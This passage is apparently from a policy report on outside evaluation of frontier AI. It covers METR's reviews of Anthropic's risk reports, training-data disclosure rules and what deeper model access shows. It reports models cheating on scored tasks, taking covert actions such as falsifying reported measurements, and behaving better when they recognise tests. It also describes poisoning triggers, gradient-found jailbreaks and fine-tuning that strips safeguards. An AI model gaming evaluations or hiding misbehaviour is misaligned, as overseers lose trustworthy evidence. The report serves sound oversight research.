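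METR's reviewers said they would have been less confident if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents. It was sensible for them to consider this evidence, but Anthropic could not have included it in its report before release. The report's argument was therefore weaker than METR's agreement with its conclusion might suggest.

METR reviewed both the version it had received in February and a revised version from March, and recommended reading its review of the earlier one. In the pilot project, METR had commented on several drafts but published only its review of the last one. An earlier version of that review had listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, but the published one listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones, partly because Anthropic had fixed many of the original issues. Such corrections improve a report, but unless the reviewer also publishes its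 criticism of the original, outsiders will overestimate how reliable the developer's own work was.

### May 2026: the missing survey answer

Anthropic made a different argument in the next report. It claimed there was very little risk that Opus 4.6 or a weaker model would cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Opus 4.6 had done so well on most of the company's autonomy tests that they were no longer informative, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher at the company within three months, with modest improvements to its tools.

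Anthropic reported the result in one sentence: "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined." Its system card for the model adds that five of the 16 participants initially chose an answer other than "unlikely", and that Anthropic then contacted them. According to Anthropic, they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

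According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question after the follow-up. The company thought this person "was clearly answering something different" and had counted the response as a no. METR proposed the more accurate statement that one participant did not directly answer and the other fifteen put the chance below 50% after the follow-up. Anthropic's report still contained the inaccurate sentence on 27 April, when METR sent the company its review.

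A careful outsider could have found out about the five employees by comparing the report with the system card, but no outsider could have found out about the missing answer without Anthropic's help. The mistake was small, affecting one response out of 16, but it made the report's sentence false because that sentence was about all the participants.

The survey's design was a bigger problem. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Fifteen people who each thought there was a 45% chance would have produced the same result as fifteen who thought there was none, and a 45% chance would not justify calling the risk very low. METR recommended adding an option such as "very unlikely", for a chance below 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

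The wording may also have encouraged reassuring answers. Employees read at the top of the survey that it was one of the main inputs for deciding whether the model had reached a higher level in Anthropic's safety policy. A heading above the crucial question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". Anthropic then sent follow-up messages only to people whose answers implied greater risk. METR had no reason to think that these messages put strong pressure on anyone, but it had received only summaries of them. It also doubted that employees could accurately judge a model's effect on their work, because it had found in its own experiments that software developers are poor at this.

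METR also objected to the reasoning, because ruling out full automation of AI research would not rule out the dangers of much faster progress. A model that wrote all the code, ran the experiments and analysed the results could speed up research enormously, even if people still chose its direction.

METR (2026) concluded that the evidence was "inadequate" to establish that the risk was very low, but drew on other evidence to agree that the risk was very low. METR had its own test results for Opus 4.6, and the model had been in public use for months without credible reports that it was automating any dangerous field of science. Some of what Anthropic shared privately also pointed towards low risk, including examples of the model's mistakes and data on how staff used it. Without the outside evidence, METR would have asked for much more information and might have rejected the claim that the risk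 was very low.

A reader who learned only that METR agreed with Anthropic would have missed the most useful finding. An outside review needs to judge the developer's conclusion and the argument for it separately, because the next model may not have had months of public use to make up for a weak argument.

### October and November 2026: the same report, with different access

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covered unreleased models as well as public ones. Its misalignment section alone made eight main claims, including that the models were unlikely to have strong covert abilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Anthropic acknowledged that it might be wrong about covert abilities and that its models might recognise tests more often than it believed.

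METR reviewed this part in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, described their work as relatively lightweight. They relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, without the wider access to company information that METR was about to receive. Anthropic removed nothing from their review, and they changed no conclusions in response to its comments, which is reassuring about their freedom to publish. Still, reviewers who have only the developer's report can test its logic but have little chance of noticing an inaccurate summary like the one in the May case.

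For the section on automated research, METR had much better access. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, drew on the private report and extensive other internal data. The review was part of a larger project in which METR received benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training measurements and time with Anthropic's researchers, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR did not ask to use the unreleased models itself, and Anthropic could decline individual requests.

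METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. The disagreement depended on one number, the size of the speed-up from AI. In the public report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version was less definite, with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

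METR used figures in the private report to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because of Anthropic's own policy, though it is scientifically negligible given how uncertain such estimates are. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the policy's threshold is progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. The speed-up must also be plausibly due to AI rather than, for example, to faster growth in computing power. Cotra works at METR but took no part in this project and had not seen the private report. She concluded from the published material that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic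 said in an investor filing that week that it "may imminently meet" it.

The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, so it was not false in the way the survey summary had been. But most readers would have taken it to mean that the company was safely below two, and they could not have known that Anthropic thought it might be above two. Anthropic could have corrected that impression by publishing just its estimate and the uncertainty around it.

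Even readers of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a separate study of the same speed-up, could not check its whole argument. The reviewers disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative.

### Levels of assurance

These five reviews came from the same organisation and concerned the same developer, but they do not deserve equal confidence. Brundage and colleagues proposed a scale of AI Assurance Levels, from AAL-1 to AAL-4, to make such differences clear. The levels describe how thoroughly an auditor has checked, not how safe the company is.

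At AAL-1, an auditor examines particular systems for a limited time. The auditor sees some non-public information but still depends heavily on the company's statements, and can judge whether the company's case is sound if those statements are true. An AAL-2 audit covers the company more broadly, including how it makes decisions and manages risk. The auditor needs more internal records and contact with staff, and can confirm more of the important facts independently.

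AAL-3 requires deeper access over a longer period, so the auditor can give a high degree of assurance while relying much less on the company's word. AAL-4 involves continuous checking that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. This could provide enough assurance for an international treaty, under which governments would have to rely on claims by companies in rival countries. Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers and did not think the highest levels were achievable yet.

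On this scale, METR's October 2026 review belongs at AAL-1 because it depended entirely on one document from Anthropic. The November work was closer to AAL-2 in depth of access, but it covered one kind of risk rather than the whole company. Anthropic says its newer arrangements aim to close the gap between what evaluators and Anthropic itself understand about its systems, which would require evaluators to do more than read finished reports.

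### Can a developer mislead its reviewers?

A developer that chooses what reviewers see can mislead them without lying. Suppose it runs 20 tests, gets worrying results in five, and hands over only the other 15. Each document would be genuine and the reviewers could reproduce every calculation, but their conclusion would still be wrong. Handing over more documents would not solve the problem if the developer still chose which ones.

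After the 2025 review, METR acknowledged that it had to assume good faith in many of Anthropic's answers and that its methods would not withstand a developer trying to game the process. Of the two clearest errors it uncovered, METR learned about the pressure on the chain of thought because Anthropic investigated and reported back, and about the missing survey answer because Anthropic disclosed it. The reviews were good at finding honest mistakes, but a dishonest company could have replied differently in both cases, and METR would have had little chance of noticing.

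Honest mistakes are still worth finding, and they may well be more common than deliberate deception. To fool a persistent reviewer, a company would also have to keep its written answers, internal records and employees' accounts consistent. Deception is more likely to be exposed if reviewers choose whom to interview and which records to inspect. They would need to see a full list of the company's tests, including abandoned ones, so that they could ask about any missing from the evidence it presented.

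Claims that nothing went wrong need particular care, because a developer that barely looked for serious incidents can truthfully report that it found none. In 2025 METR recommended that Anthropic put more effort into finding and recording incidents and share the records with reviewers. It also suggested testing the company's monitors on models with deliberately planted faults, or on incidents that people had already identified. If a monitor misses most known cases, its failure to find new ones is very weak evidence that there are none.

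Outside evidence offers some protection too, since a developer cannot easily control it. In March and May, METR relied partly on the public's experience with Opus 4.6. The public has no experience with a model that only the developer's staff have used. As companies use unreleased models more in their own research, reviewers will need more of the internal evidence.

Access alone will not settle every dispute. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people talk of "verifying" and "auditing" before the science can support it. Developers rarely make structured claims about loss of control that anyone could clearly confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring that risk, so two competent reviewers could read the same files and reach different conclusions. She argues that safety standards cannot develop while everyone has to rely on opaque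 judgments, which is a reason to show the evidence to more than a few chosen evaluators.

Publishing everything would give away training methods and might help people misuse the models, but publishing much of what readers lacked in these cases would have done neither. Anthropic could have published the number of employees who answered its survey question, and its central estimate of how much AI was speeding up research, without showing competitors how to achieve the same speedup.

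## What should developers disclose about training data?

A frontier model learns first from trillions of words of web pages, books and code, and then from smaller collections of examples, ratings and tasks that shape its behaviour. This material is hard to share because the developer has paid to gather it, may face lawsuits over it, and often has no right to pass it on. But researchers rarely need all of it. For some safety questions, a few sentences describing the data or a tool for searching it would be enough.

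### Five safety questions

Test questions can leak into training data. Suppose a model can answer half the questions on a 100-question test, but it saw 20 of them, with answers, during training. It will get those 20 right and about 40 of the other 80, so it will score about 60% instead of 50%. A leak like this makes the model look more dangerous than it is on a test of dangerous knowledge, and safer than it is on a test of good behaviour. Developers could publish how much overlap they found between test questions and training data and how they looked for it, which none of the companies in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index did adequately. To check the figure, researchers need a tool that searches the training data, but an exact search would miss paraphrases and translations. Researchers who enter secret test questions into a developer's tool also reveal them to the developer, unless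 the developer cannot see the searches.

Researchers also want to know whether a developer taught a behaviour or it emerged unintentionally. If a model admits its mistakes because it was trained on thousands of similar cases, its honesty in those cases is weak evidence that it will be honest in unfamiliar ones. OpenAI revised the GPT-6 Astra system card partly to explain how one of its "honeypot" tests, which tempt a model to misbehave, related to the model's training. Such an explanation helps, but researchers need the later-stage training data to check it, including what the developer rewarded. Searching that data for keywords would not be enough, because examples can teach a habit without naming it.

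Some experimental evidence supports giving auditors this data. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites an earlier "auditing game" in which a team with a model's weights and training data discovered the model's hidden objective, while a team with only black-box access did not. The successful team had both the weights and the data, so the comparison does not show how much the data contributed.

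Models memorise some of their training data, which may include private details. Goyal and colleagues note that people can extract training text even through ordinary access. But a phone number in a model's answer might be invented, and researchers would need to search the training data to check whether it was copied. To estimate how much a model has memorised overall, they need a random sample of the data. They can then give the model the beginning of each passage and count how often it reproduces the rest.

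Poisoning is the hardest of the five problems to check for. An attacker might plant web pages that teach a model to behave differently when a prompt contains a certain phrase. A search tool helps only someone who already suspects the phrase, and sampling is unlikely to find the pages. If 1,000 of 10 billion documents are poisoned, a random sample of a million has about a 10% chance of containing at least one. Researchers would need to run their own detection methods over the full data, with records of where and when the developer obtained each document.

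The last question is whether the developer filtered out hazardous material, such as detailed work on making viruses more dangerous. A summary can describe what the filter was meant to remove. Researchers can then search for documents it missed. A sample works better for this than for detecting poisoning. If one document in 10,000 is hazardous, a sample of 100,000 should contain about ten.

A dataset of ten trillion tokens (the word fragments that models process) contains roughly 7.5 trillion English words, which would take one person about 48,000 years to read at 300 words a minute without a break. Even researchers with all the data would have to rely on software and samples to check it.

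### The European Union's template

The EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of its training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what the summary must contain for all stages of training, including fine-tuning and alignment, with different requirements for each source of data.

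| Source | What the provider must publish |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | A name and link for each large dataset, meaning one that exceeds 3% of the public data of its type (such as text or video), and a general description of the others |
| Data licensed from rightsholders | Whether the provider has commercial licences, and for which types of data |
| Other private datasets | Names of the main ones if they are publicly known, and otherwise a general description |
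| Web pages collected by the provider | The crawler's name, purpose and behaviour, the dates, the kinds of site, and the top 10% of domain names by amount of content |
| Users | Whether the provider trained on conversations with the model or data from its other products, and which products |
| Synthetic data (made by AI) | The names of any general-purpose models on the market that produced it, and information about other models used |
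| Anything else | A description, for example of digitised books or examples written by people |

Providers also choose one of three very broad size ranges for each type of data. For text, the ranges are under one billion tokens, one billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion. Providers do not have to reveal the exact mix of sources or list individual works. Smaller companies need only name the top 5% of domains or the top 1,000, whichever is lower.

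The European Commission lists scientific research among the purposes of the training data summary, but the most detailed fields mainly help copyright holders. A separate part covers how the provider respected copyright opt-outs and removed illegal content. That part does not cover the hazardous material that worries many safety researchers, because a published virology paper can be dangerous and legal. The template has no field for overlap between training data and tests, memorisation or poisoning.

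The duty took effect on 2 August 2025, and providers of models placed on the market before then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Open-source models are not exempt. Since 2 August 2026 the EU's AI Office has been able to demand corrections and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The office can check whether a provider filled in the template correctly, but it will not check whether particular works were in the data.

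### California's AB 2013

California's law requires less detail about web sources but more about how developers processed the data. It covers generative AI systems released since 1 January 2022 and available to Californians, whether free or paid (California Legislature, 2024). Developers had to publish a high-level summary of their datasets by 1 January 2026 and must do so for each later release. AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, lists exemptions for systems focused on security, aircraft operation and national defence.

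The law requires developers to cover twelve topics, including the datasets' sources, the types of data in them, whether the data is copyrighted, licensed or in the public domain, and whether it contains personal information. Developers must also disclose any use of synthetic data, when they collected the data and when they first used it. According to the law firm Goodwin (2025), they must describe any cleaning or other modification of a dataset and say why they made it. This requirement goes further than the EU template and could cover the removal of hazardous material, though a one-line answer might satisfy the law. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic kept their first disclosures broad and avoided details of particular datasets.

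### What companies have published in Europe

In January 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, researchers at Mozilla and the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, searched for training data summaries that followed the EU template. They reported finding four, none of them from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral or xAI (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026). They also assessed a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4, although Microsoft had not labelled it as a summary under the EU AI Act.

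The researchers scored each document on up to 242 points and combined the results into two percentages. "Transparency" measured whether the information was clear, complete, consistent and correct. "Usefulness" measured whether people could find, understand and act on it. The summary for Apertus, a family of models from the Swiss AI Initiative, scored highest, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. Phi-4's document scored 33% and 25%. Microsoft answered a question about data by saying that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

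These scores mostly measure how well a company filled in the template. Bria, an image model trained only on licensed data, scored 95% for usefulness partly because the template requires little information about licensed data. Blankvoort and colleagues had one person score each summary and another verify it, and they recorded no disagreements. Having two people score each summary independently would have tested the method better.

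More companies published summaries as enforcement approached. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) described most as mediocre or poor. No provider had named the websites it crawled, although the template requires a list. Most providers said they had used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but did not identify the version. If outsiders knew the version, they could examine the same archive for leaked tests or suspicious pages, even if they could not tell which pages the developer had kept.

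AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* reports that by early December its researchers had found 80 summaries of training data and graded 64 of them. Small open projects such as Pleias and Apertus got the best grades. OpenAI's and Anthropic's summaries all got D+ for usefulness. For transparency, OpenAI's all got C+ and Anthropic's got C or C+. The researchers could not find summaries for another 46 models that they thought needed one, including Claude Opus 4.6, which two of METR's reviews focused on.

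### The GPT-6 Astra summary

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a seven-page document dated the day before the model's release, answers none of the five safety questions.

| Safety question | What OpenAI disclosed |
|---|---|
| Did test questions leak into training? | Nothing about tests, though OpenAI removed duplicate material from public datasets |
| Did OpenAI teach a behaviour, or did it emerge? | AI models may have written training examples for purposes including "safety, and evaluation", but OpenAI does not describe the behaviours they taught |
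| What did the model memorise? | Filters reduce personal information, but there is no measurement of memorisation |
| Did anyone poison the data? | Nothing about poisoning, and too little about sources for outsiders to investigate |
| Did OpenAI remove hazardous material? | "Safety filtering", with no account of what it removed or missed |

OpenAI names only one public dataset, Common Crawl, without a version. Where the template asks for domain names, OpenAI lists categories such as "patent, and other technical repositories". It also writes that its measures against illegal content "may include" keyword rules and automated classifiers, which leaves open whether it used them for Astra. OpenAI published these disclosures nine days after the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information, which Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for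 information* dates to 24 August.

The summary still includes some useful facts missing from the system card's short account of training. Some of the data dates from as late as 6 August 2026, so researchers should be suspicious of Astra's scores on any test whose answers were public before then. OpenAI also used GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 to generate training data, which gives researchers reason to look for faults that Astra shares with those models.

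Claude Opus 5 is a more worrying example. According to Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), some of the model's synthetic data came from Anthropic models that were never on the market, and some training data may have come from employees' use of internal versions. In its 2025 sabotage report, Anthropic had considered the risk that a misaligned model might poison its successors' training data. Outsiders now know that unreleased models contributed to a successor's training, but they can't check whether anything went wrong because they have neither the data nor the models.

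### What open data makes possible

A few developers publish all their training data along with the model. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle, releases the weights, training data, code and intermediate checkpoints of its OLMo models. In 2025 it added OLMoTrace, a tool that finds long stretches of an OLMo answer that appear word for word in the training data and shows the user the original documents. A researcher who suspects that OLMo memorised a test answer can look for it in seconds. With a closed model, the researcher can only guess from the model's behaviour or ask the developer.

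An OLMoTrace match shows that the text was in the training data, but not that it caused the answer, since a common phrase may appear in thousands of documents. OLMoTrace can also miss a source that the model paraphrased. But because the data and checkpoints are public, researchers can retrain a model without certain documents to see whether its behaviour changes. Retraining is expensive for a large model, but for a small one it provides much better evidence than any search.

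Open data can also reveal problems that the people who compiled it missed. In 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory found child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a public collection of links to images that developers had used to train image generators. Thiel didn't need a company's permission to examine the collection. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) cites his study, among other evidence, in support of AB 2013.

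Fully open models are less capable than the best closed ones, and their developers train them differently. Results from OLMo therefore can't show what is in Astra's data or how that data affects Astra. Open models are most useful for developing methods, such as poisoning detection, that evaluators could later apply inside a closed company.

### Why developers keep data secret

Copyright gives developers a strong motive for secrecy, because a detailed list of their training data could help people sue. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments, and the AI Accountability Lab found that none of the data sources in current training lawsuits appeared in the EU summaries. The risk of lawsuits is a poor reason to withhold this information from the public, since the summaries exist partly to help people enforce their rights. A confidentiality agreement with evaluators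 would not fully remove the risk, because a court could order them to hand over their notes. But none of the five safety questions requires a catalogue of copyrighted works, and evaluators could agree to record only what bears on safety.

Companies also fear helping competitors. Challenging AB 2013 in court, xAI argued that datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", as Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reported. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continued. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) explains that the judge accepted that datasets could in theory be trade secrets, but found xAI's claims too general. The company appealed, and the appeals court heard the case on 18 November but had not ruled ten days later, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies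 to reveal their training data?*

Evaluators who cannot take copies away could help a rival only by passing on what they remember, whatever the courts decide about public summaries. Brundage and colleagues recommend a waiting period before people move between auditing and industry jobs. They also suggest that AI could analyse or summarise material too sensitive for auditors to see directly. An auditor relying on such a summary would need a way to check that the AI had left nothing out.

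Privacy is a better reason for caution, particularly with users' conversations. Someone who lets a company train on their chats has not agreed to let an outside evaluator read them, even one bound by a confidentiality agreement. Evaluators can often avoid the problem by using a search tool that counts matches without showing the text, or by working with samples from which the company has removed personal details. Privacy is a much weaker objection to disclosing web pages that anyone can read.

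Publishing some data could also help people cause harm. The documents caught by a biological-weapons filter would give a terrorist relevant material already collected in one place, and an attacker could use a full list of crawled sites to choose where to plant poisoned pages. Government institutes that already handle such material could check the filter privately.

Developers could publish more without raising any of these objections. They could disclose which version of Common Crawl they used, how much their training data overlaps with each test they report, which broad categories of hazardous material they filtered out, and the filter's error rate on a sample. Evaluators bound by confidentiality should get private search tools, random samples, and the examples and rewards used in later training. To check for poisoning, they would need to run their own software over the full data on the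 developer's machines.

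## What can evaluators learn from deeper access to a model?

Training data gives evaluators clues about what a model might have learned, but they have to run the model to find out what it does. How much they learn depends on what the developer lets them see and change. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued that evaluators with only black-box access will miss problems they could find by examining the model's internals or the company's records.

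### Black-box access

With black-box access, evaluators can run standard sets of questions, handwrite prompts meant to make the model misbehave, and use a program to search for such prompts by trial and error. They can also develop attacks on a model whose weights are public and then try them on the closed one.

These methods can measure much of what a model knows. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio gave the model a virology test. OpenAI's system card records a score of about 41%, compared with about 23% for human experts answering questions chosen to suit their fields.

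Black-box tests are much weaker evidence that a model will not do something. Suppose evaluators run n independent trials and see no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

If evaluators run a large number of trials, n, and see no failures, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 3,000 clean trials, for example, the bound is about 1 in 1,000. But if customers send 100 million requests, a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean 100,000 failures. To lower the bound to one expected failure in those requests, evaluators would need 300 million clean trials.

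The true rate may be far below the bound. However, the calculation assumes that the trials resemble real use, and attackers don't choose their prompts at random. Casper and colleagues point out that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions.

The bound fails if a model behaves differently when it detects a test. Suppose it recognises 90% of the 3,000 trials as tests and behaves well in all of them. Only the other 300 trials show how it behaves in real use, so the bound rises to 1 in 100, or a million failures in 100 million requests. If the model recognises every trial, the clean results are compatible with any failure rate in real use. Evaluators with only black-box access can't correct for this, because they don't know which trials the model recognised.

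Models' awareness of being tested has already interfered with real evaluations. In January 2026, Anthropic gave Apollo Research two early checkpoints of Claude Opus 4.6. In *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, Ivanov interpreted Apollo's account in the system card to mean that the model was too aware of being tested for Apollo to evaluate its alignment properly.

### Grey-box access

To learn what a model can do, evaluators need a version that doesn't refuse, which developers call a helpful-only model. With its safeguards on, GPT-5 refused every prompt in SecureBio's longer biology tasks, while the helpful-only version scored 0.975 out of 1 on one of them. The refusals were a good sign for the safeguards, but anyone who tested only the finished product would have learned nothing about an ability that would matter if someone got around those safeguards.

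Evaluators can also use a helpful-only model to measure how much a model's good behaviour depends on its safety training. In *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)*, Apollo Research measured how often models acted covertly in 24 simulated environments, for example by falsifying measurements they had to report to an auditor. The rate was 2.46% for GPT-5 and 28.36% for the helpful-only version. Customers don't face the higher rate because they can't use the helpful-only version, but safety training can be fragile. Casper and colleagues cite several experiments in which researchers almost entirely removed a language model's safeguards by fine-tuning it on a small number of harmful examples. Evaluators who can fine-tune a model can test how easily its safeguards can be removed.

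Another form of grey-box access is the raw chain of thought, which METR used in evaluating whether GPT-5, or other models in the near future, could cause a catastrophic loss of control. METR tested GPT-5 on long computer tasks, but a low score is reassuring only if the model was trying, and a failed task can look the same whether the model couldn't do it or chose not to. It may also be hard to tell from a successful task whether the model solved the problem or exploited a flaw in the scoring.

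METR used AI to review GPT-5's raw reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), this review helped show that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, and it detected many cases of cheating. METR also relied on OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist", like the one it later sent to Anthropic. Access to the raw reasoning made the evaluation much stronger, but METR still had to trust OpenAI about whether the reasoning was a fair record. METR used the same mix of test results, reasoning and company statements to assess a later model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

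METR's public report left out details of the checklist and some longer extracts from the reasoning, but Sato, who works at METR, said that these omissions did not affect the report's conclusions.

In separate experiments, METR studied whether models' written reasoning shows when they use a clue to answer a question. When a model had to reason in writing to use the clue, the text almost always contained enough information for an automated monitor to detect its use. This is encouraging for detecting complex misbehaviour that requires planning, but less relevant to simple misbehaviour that a model can carry out without writing anything down.

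METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows how much a result can depend on noticing cheating. METR (2026) received the final checkpoint, a less restricted ("railfree") version and the raw chain of thought. It tried to estimate the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for software tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.

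METR didn't consider any of these estimates robust. It caught Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same setup. An evaluator who recorded only whether each answer passed would have got the highest estimate and might have trusted it.

Access to output probabilities helps evaluators detect rare behaviour. If a model gives a certain answer once in 10,000 attempts, evaluators need about 30,000 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing it. If they can see the probabilities, one query can show that the answer has a probability of 0.0001. This works best for short answers, because a model could word a long one in many ways. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) suggests that such access could partly make up for a short evaluation, since evaluators would get more precise results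 from fewer samples.

Evaluators can also study a product's defences separately if they see how its classifiers respond to each input and output. OpenAI and Anthropic have given the British and American government institutes several versions of their safeguards, with details such as classifier scores. Testers can use these scores to tell when a refused prompt almost got through, which customers can't tell from the refusal alone.

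### White-box access

White-box access makes attacks more efficient. Evaluators can calculate a gradient, which measures how a small change in each part of the input would affect the output. A program can then use the gradient to move step by step toward a prompt that makes the model fail, rather than trying prompts blindly. This is harder with text than with images, because a word can't change by a tiny amount, but researchers have found workarounds. According to Casper and colleagues, several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were found by using such methods on a public model and then trying the resulting prompts on the closed ones. These prompts often look like gibberish, so human testers would have been very unlikely to think of them.

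Evaluators can also change the model's internal activity directly. If an attacker has poisoned the training data so that a certain phrase triggers misbehaviour, evaluators may be able to discover the misbehaviour without knowing the phrase, by pushing the model into an internal state like the one the phrase would cause.

A third use of deeper access is to look for information inside the model. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might adjust its answers to suit a user's politics. Black-box testers could only collect conversations and look for signs of bias. If white-box testers couldn't tell conservative users from liberal ones by examining the model's internal activity, they would have stronger evidence that it doesn't treat the two groups differently.

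Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with AVERI, argues that evaluators now need white-box methods to deal with models that recognise tests. In an earlier project with OpenAI, Apollo edited the reasoning of the model o3. When the researchers removed passages about being tested, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, it fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. The model behaved worse when it wasn't reasoning about a test, and the 3/n bound is misleading in that situation.

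Apollo could show this only because it could change the reasoning. Just reading it would have given weaker evidence. With GPT-5, Apollo had found that awareness of a test correlated with honest behaviour, but it later decided that the correlation was not clear evidence that one depended on the other.

Editing the chain of thought helps only when a model writes down its suspicions. Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos Preview and found signs of unwritten test awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for written awareness. Anthropic also suppressed the internal patterns associated with test awareness in Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, and some forms of misaligned behaviour became more common. If suppression worked perfectly, evaluators could once again treat clean trials as evidence of how a model behaves in real use. In practice, they would have to check that suppression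 had removed the awareness without changing anything else important.

Anthropic's own staff produced these results. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that outside evaluators had not yet piloted white-box access on closed models. Apollo's paper recommends that outside evaluators get the same kinds of access as a company's internal testers, unless the company can show that the evaluators don't need it or that an alternative works as well. The recommended minimum is access to raw chains of thought, fine-tuning, models with fewer safeguards, and internal activity. Apollo is an evaluator and would benefit from this rule, but the rule is reasonable because if a developer uses an internal experiment to argue that its model is safe, someone outside the company should be able to repeat it.

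### Is white-box access worth the trouble?

A developer might object that white-box methods are immature and that skilled black-box testers already find a great deal. Casper and colleagues concede that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive with white-box ones, and that people have written some of the most effective attack prompts by hand. METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating without any access to its internal activity. Researchers are still working out how far they can trust their interpretations of a model's internal activity.

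In November 2026, Goyal and colleagues tried to measure what internal access adds. They described an auditor's resources with three quantities: ℓ, how far into the model the auditor can see; n, the number of queries or examples; and p, the size of the auditor's probe, a small neural network trained to do the audit. For each combination of resources, they tried different probe designs and recorded the best result, P(ℓ, n, p). They drew level curves through combinations that gave equally good audits. If one curve includes both deep access with few queries and shallow access with many queries, an auditor can make up for shallow access with more queries.

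The value of access varied greatly among the three tasks they studied.

| Audit task | Models | What improved the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | More queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was large enough, and more access by only 0.01 to 0.03 |
| Detect a developer who reports the model's response to a different input | 1,500 small classifiers | Probes that saw only yes-or-no predictions did no better than guessing, and access to internal layers helped most |
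| Detect lies | Four public language models | The first internal layer the probe could see raised the score by 0.13, and each further layer by 0.01 or less |

The first result makes sense because the gap depends only on the model's outputs, so an auditor mainly needs enough of them. In the second task, the developer substituted plausible-looking responses, and the auditor needed internal evidence to notice that they didn't match the inputs. Evaluators who suspect a company might cheat therefore have a particularly good reason to ask for deeper access.

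The score for lie detection is the chance that the probe rates a randomly chosen lie as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest reply. Guessing would score 0.5. On average, a probe with 3,000 examples but no internal access scored 0.90, slightly below the 0.92 for a probe with 100 examples and access to a single internal layer. A probe with 3,000 examples and one layer scored 0.98.

However, these probes were tested on the same type of lie they had been trained on. When Goyal and colleagues tested the best-equipped probes on other types, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On one type, the probes for two models did no better than guessing. Extra access sometimes worsened results on unfamiliar lies, perhaps because the probes had learned details specific to their training examples. The researchers also cite earlier work in which white-box probes for deception only slightly outperformed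 black-box ones.

Safety evaluators would often look for deception that nobody has labelled in advance, so the lower scores are more relevant to them. If a probe finds no sign of lying, that is not good evidence that the model is honest. But Goyal and colleagues tested a limited range of probes, and two of their three tasks used tiny models. Better methods might do more with the same access.

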